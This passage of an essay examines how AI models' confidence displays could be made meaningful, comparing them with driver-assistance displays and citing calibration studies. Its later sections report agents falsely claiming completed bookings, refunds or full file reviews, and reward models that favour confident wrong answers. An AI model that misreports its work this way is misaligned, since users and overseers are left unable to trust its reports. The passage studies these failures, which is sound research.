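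Organisations can also pool their checks. In a firm of 50 people, each person would need to check only three answers to reach 150, which might take an afternoon instead of a year. The firm would need to choose the answers at random from those with the same label and give them to people able to judge them. It could also give some checkers answers with known errors, to see how many errors the checks miss.

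A third possibility is to show past accuracy beside the label. The tenant might see "high confidence" and, below it, "184 of 200 such answers about housing law were right". The developer should reset the record when it changes the model.

It is unclear whether people would use such a record. The closest evidence here is Kraus and colleagues' second experiment, in which information and practice before the drive kept trust steady through a malfunction. But that information explained the cause of a failure, not its frequency, and steady trust doesn't mean that people check the right answers. Someone who sees that 92 per cent of answers were right might also decide that checking is a waste of time, even when a mistake would have serious consequences.

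A record of a system's errors shouldn't rely on complaints. Ford learned of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes days or weeks later, one from a post on a message board and the other from an enquiry by the NTSB. The data from its cars didn't show whether the airbags had gone off. US manufacturers must report serious crashes involving partial automation. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents and Ford reported 35. The NTSB thinks differences between the systems are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its incidents from data sent by the cars, so a manufacturer with few reports may not hear about most of its crashes. The developer of an AI assistant is likely to hear about even fewer of the assistant's errors, because users can't report mistakes they don't notice.

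## What users want from the system and what the confidence refers to

Even a confidence label with a proven record helps only if users know what the confidence refers to. Drivers rarely have to wonder, because nearly all of them want to arrive safely, so a car's display can simply refer to whether the car can handle the next stretch of road. Failure is usually easy to recognise, because the car drifts out of its lane or brakes too late. The driver can respond only by carrying on, watching more closely or taking over. A displayed heart that beats faster in fog therefore gives drivers enough information without an explanation.

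People's reasons for using an assistant vary much more. The tenant might ask how much notice a landlord must give, then have the assistant draft a letter of complaint, fix the script that tracks their household bills, and advise them on whether to move out. "High confidence" would mean something different for each request.

### Four uses of an assistant

| Use | What "confident" could mean | Whether anyone can score it | What the user can do when it is low |
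|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | The answer is true | Yes, against a reliable source | Look it up |
| Draft letter | The letter suits its purpose | Only by asking readers or waiting for the result | Ask for another version |
| Code change | The code passes the tests, or is good enough to keep | Yes for the tests, by expert review for the rest | Run more tests or read the code |
| Personal advice | The advice is right for this person | Rarely | Give more detail or ask someone who knows them |

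Factual answers are the easiest to score, but only if the question is complete. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly downloadable models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without a key detail. For example, "Geronimo" became "this chief" in a question about which tribe he led. The models asked for clarification or declined on only 33.7 per cent of the incomplete questions. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 39.1 to 52.0 per cent.

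The wording of the answers rarely showed this. The models hedged 27.3 per cent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 per cent of their wrong answers to complete ones, but the difference was not significant. Only 5.7 per cent of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. The researchers had instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged both hedges and questions.

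A letter has no single correct version to check the model's confidence against. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) addresses this problem for creative writing by treating the story that people preferred as the correct one. In a small illustration, text to which the model gave a lower probability was also less likely to match the preferred story. But this kind of score measures agreement with readers' taste, and a letter that most readers like could still anger the landlord. A confidence display also matters less for a letter, because the tenant can read it and judge it for themselves.

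Passing automated tests doesn't guarantee that a project would accept a piece of code, even though tests make code seem easier to judge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 changes by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human changes that the projects had in fact accepted. Their reasons ranged from poor style to not fixing the problem. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result is not a limit on what they could do. But it does show that a label of "90 per cent" could be accurate as the chance of passing the tests and far too high as the chance of a project accepting the change. Tests may also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI points out, developers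 often write them to check one particular fix.

Personal advice is the hardest to score. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) reports that confidence estimates work poorly on questions such as "How to stay healthy?", which don't specify what a good answer would cover. Whether the tenant should move out depends on their savings, their job and how much they like the flat, and nobody will see how the other choice would have turned out.

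People may also want more from advice than a correct judgement. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot whose visible reasoning emphasised expertise. Many found it competent and logical, but some felt dismissed by its lack of empathy and were less willing to follow its suggestions. The assistant could still give a confidence level for the factual parts of its advice, such as the notice period, without giving a percentage for the decision.

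### Where one indicator is enough

Some uses of an assistant are much closer to driving. A programmer who asks which version of a library introduced a function wants a true answer, and can look it up if the assistant's confidence is low. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) tested models on developers' factual questions and found that all were overconfident, but that accuracy rose with stated confidence for every model. The assistant's developer can correct this kind of overconfidence by relabelling the levels, so a single indicator could work much as the heartbeat display does in a car.

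The indicator would need a better source than the assistant's ordinary wording. In Sadi and colleagues' study, the models' unprompted hedges barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 even with the complete questions included.

For code, the case for a single indicator is weaker because the available signals are poor. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 uncertainty measures on programs from four small open models. Even the best measure for each model and test set had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.70, and no measure was consistently best.

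Larger models had similar trouble. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted 100 difficult tasks, then the same model reviewed each result and estimated its chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 per cent when the true rate was 35 per cent, and its AUROC was 0.58. When the reviewers made estimates during the work, their confidence usually fell over time, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. These models are now about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

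Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which made the estimates less overconfident. In one case, confidence fell from 85 to 25 per cent because the reviewer noticed that another part of the program would leave out the new data, and the change had in fact failed. The reviewer's reason is more useful to a programmer than either percentage because it shows where to look. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) similarly aims to mark the parts of a program most likely to need changes, so that programmers can start their review there.

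When good tests exist, "passed all 40 tests" would probably be a better single indicator than the model's estimate, as long as the programmer remembers that the tests don't cover style.

### Booking a trip

Suppose someone asks an agent on a Wednesday to book a flight to Lisbon for "next Friday" and a hotel near a conference. The agent could misunderstand the request, since "next Friday" might be two days away or nine. It could get a fact wrong, such as the hotel's distance from the conference. Or it could report a booking that never went through.

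The invented figures below are for two such trips. Each percentage applies only if everything above it is right, so multiplying the three gives the chance that the whole trip is right.

| | Trip A | Trip B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understood the request | 70% | 98% |
| The facts are right | 95% | 95% |
| The bookings went through | 98% | 70% |
| Everything is right | 65% | 65% |
| What the user should do | Confirm the date before paying | Check with the airline and hotel |

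A display that showed only "65 per cent" would look the same for both trips, although the user needs to respond to them differently. On trip B, a user who assumed the date was the problem might explain it again, have the agent retry and end up with two tickets. The average of the three percentages would be worse, because 88 per cent looks reassuring. In Lee and See's terms, one overall number can change how much the user trusts the agent, but it can't make that trust more specific.

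Timing is another reason to keep the three separate. The user can settle the date before the agent spends any money, but nobody can tell whether the booking went through until afterwards. A single score at the end would come too late to stop the agent from booking the wrong Friday.

*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, similarly separates an agent's confidence in its reading of the instructions, in its plan and in the outcome of its actions. Some evidence suggests that separating them helps. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give one score for their next action and another for whether the request lacked important details. The agent asked the user for clarification if the second score was high enough.

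Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately vague. The measure was F1, which combines the share of vague requests that an agent queried with the share of its queries that were justified. On the household tasks, the average F1 across five models was 73 per cent higher with separate scores than with a single confidence score, and 36 per cent higher than with a single score that the agent could look back on at later steps. Some of the gain may have come from the fixed rule for when to ask, rather than from separating the scores.

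Agents are also unreliable at reporting whether their actions succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database had no record of either. In 1,797 simulated airline conversations, the agents failed 393 times and claimed success in 45 per cent of those failures, or about one in ten conversations overall.

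In a set of telecoms tasks, agents claimed success in only 3 per cent of the tasks they failed. This may be because the simulated customer could check the result independently, though the tasks also differed in other ways. AI models that judged success by reading the conversation were a poor substitute for that check. None had an AUROC above 0.65, because they tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. For the trip, the assistant should therefore display "booked" only when the airline's own system confirms the reservation.

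Advani's agents date from 2025 and early 2026, but newer ones have a similar problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 67.9 per cent of runs the agent did not open every file, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw just one distinctive line of it. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The software already records which files the agent opened, so it could display "31 of 40 files read" without needing a confidence estimate.

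### Who reads the display

The same number can also mean different things to different people. *Uncertainty on Display* tested this with people outside the car. In virtual reality, 26 participants had to cross a dark street as a driverless car approached. In some trials, a screen on the front of the car showed "Pedestrian Detected" and either 90 or 20 per cent. In others, the car's movement signalled its confidence. The car slowed, sped up again and then stopped, more abruptly when confidence was low. The car always stopped and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road.

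Participants felt safer and trusted the car more when it showed its confidence as a percentage than when it conveyed it through movement, and when its confidence was high rather than low. But the car braked smoothly whenever it showed a percentage, which may explain part of the preference. The study also had no condition without a confidence cue, so it can't show whether pedestrians are better off with one.

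The interviews show that a bare percentage can be unclear. Seven people thought it meant the car's confidence, six thought it meant the car's accuracy in detecting them, and four thought it was the battery level. Even someone who knows it means confidence might wonder whether the car is unsure that anyone is there or unsure that it should stop.

This ambiguity would hardly matter to a driver, because either doubt is a reason to take over, but a pedestrian can only wait or cross. The 20 per cent figure lowered people's trust in a car that was about to stop for them, and one participant objected that they only needed to know whether they could cross. Such displays may matter less when the stakes are low. *Uncertainty on Display* cites a study of delivery robots in which showing confidence had no significant effect on most measures.

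An assistant's readers sometimes differ too. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, some hedges worked about as well in French and German as in English, but less well in Japanese.

What users tell an assistant about themselves may also affect how confident its answers seem. Sadi and colleagues found that answers to medical questions became about 45 per cent longer when they added a line saying the user was a patient, a physician or a researcher. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make readers more confident without making them better at spotting errors. People who state their role might therefore get answers that seem more certain but are no more accurate, though nobody has tested this directly.

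### Why confident answers are rewarded

Drivers want automation to give them time for other things, and people who use assistants want to save effort. Both groups can treat a display of high confidence as permission to stop checking. But a driver who is falsely reassured will be in the car when the automation fails, so drivers presumably have a stronger reason than assistant users to want an accurate display, even if it interrupts them more.

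An assistant that sounds certain tends to seem more competent. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study, hedged messages made people think the AI's moves were less likely to be correct, even when the hedges were well placed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were also slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. That is reasonable if the AI is more often right when it is certain, but it also makes certainty pleasant for users even when it is unjustified.

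Users may give an AI assistant little credit for admitting that it doesn't know an answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated refusals as less confident than invented answers. Refusing some questions also did not make the system's other answers seem more confident. This result doesn't support the idea that users will trust an assistant's answers more if it sometimes declines to answer.

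Training can build in the same preference. Developers often use a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores a language model's answers during training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available reward models. All five tended to score a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. An ideal reward model might score a hedged right answer a little below a direct one, but should still score it above any wrong answer.

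These are fairly small models, so results from them don't show how the companies behind the leading assistants score answers. The bias also seems fixable. Fein and colleagues reduced it in all five models by finding and removing the pattern of internal activity associated with hedging. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers higher on those they had got wrong.

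Benchmarks add to the pressure. Kalai and colleagues complain that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". This is true of many of the best-known benchmarks, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight, including GPQA and SWE-bench. Studies have found the overconfidence we would expect from such incentives. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, and in Sadi and colleagues' study, 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers were not hedged. Neither study shows that the incentives caused the overconfidence, since models may also learn confident wording from the text they train on.

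Developers can change the incentives, but first they have to decide how bad a wrong answer is. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes penalising wrong answers in training, much as Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests, with larger penalties when the stakes are higher. For homework help, the penalty would equal the reward for a right answer, so the model should answer only if it is at least 50 per cent sure. For medical diagnosis, the penalty would be 100 times the reward, which raises the threshold to about 99 per cent.

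An assistant often can't tell what its answer will be used for. A question about the highest safe dose of paracetamol might come from a pupil with a worksheet or from a parent with a sick child. If the assistant's confidence in its answer is 80 per cent, the pupil would probably want the answer, but the assistant should tell the parent that it doesn't know and direct them to a pharmacist. A single confidence threshold for answering would fail one of them, so the assistant needs to find out what the answer is for or assume that the stakes are high.
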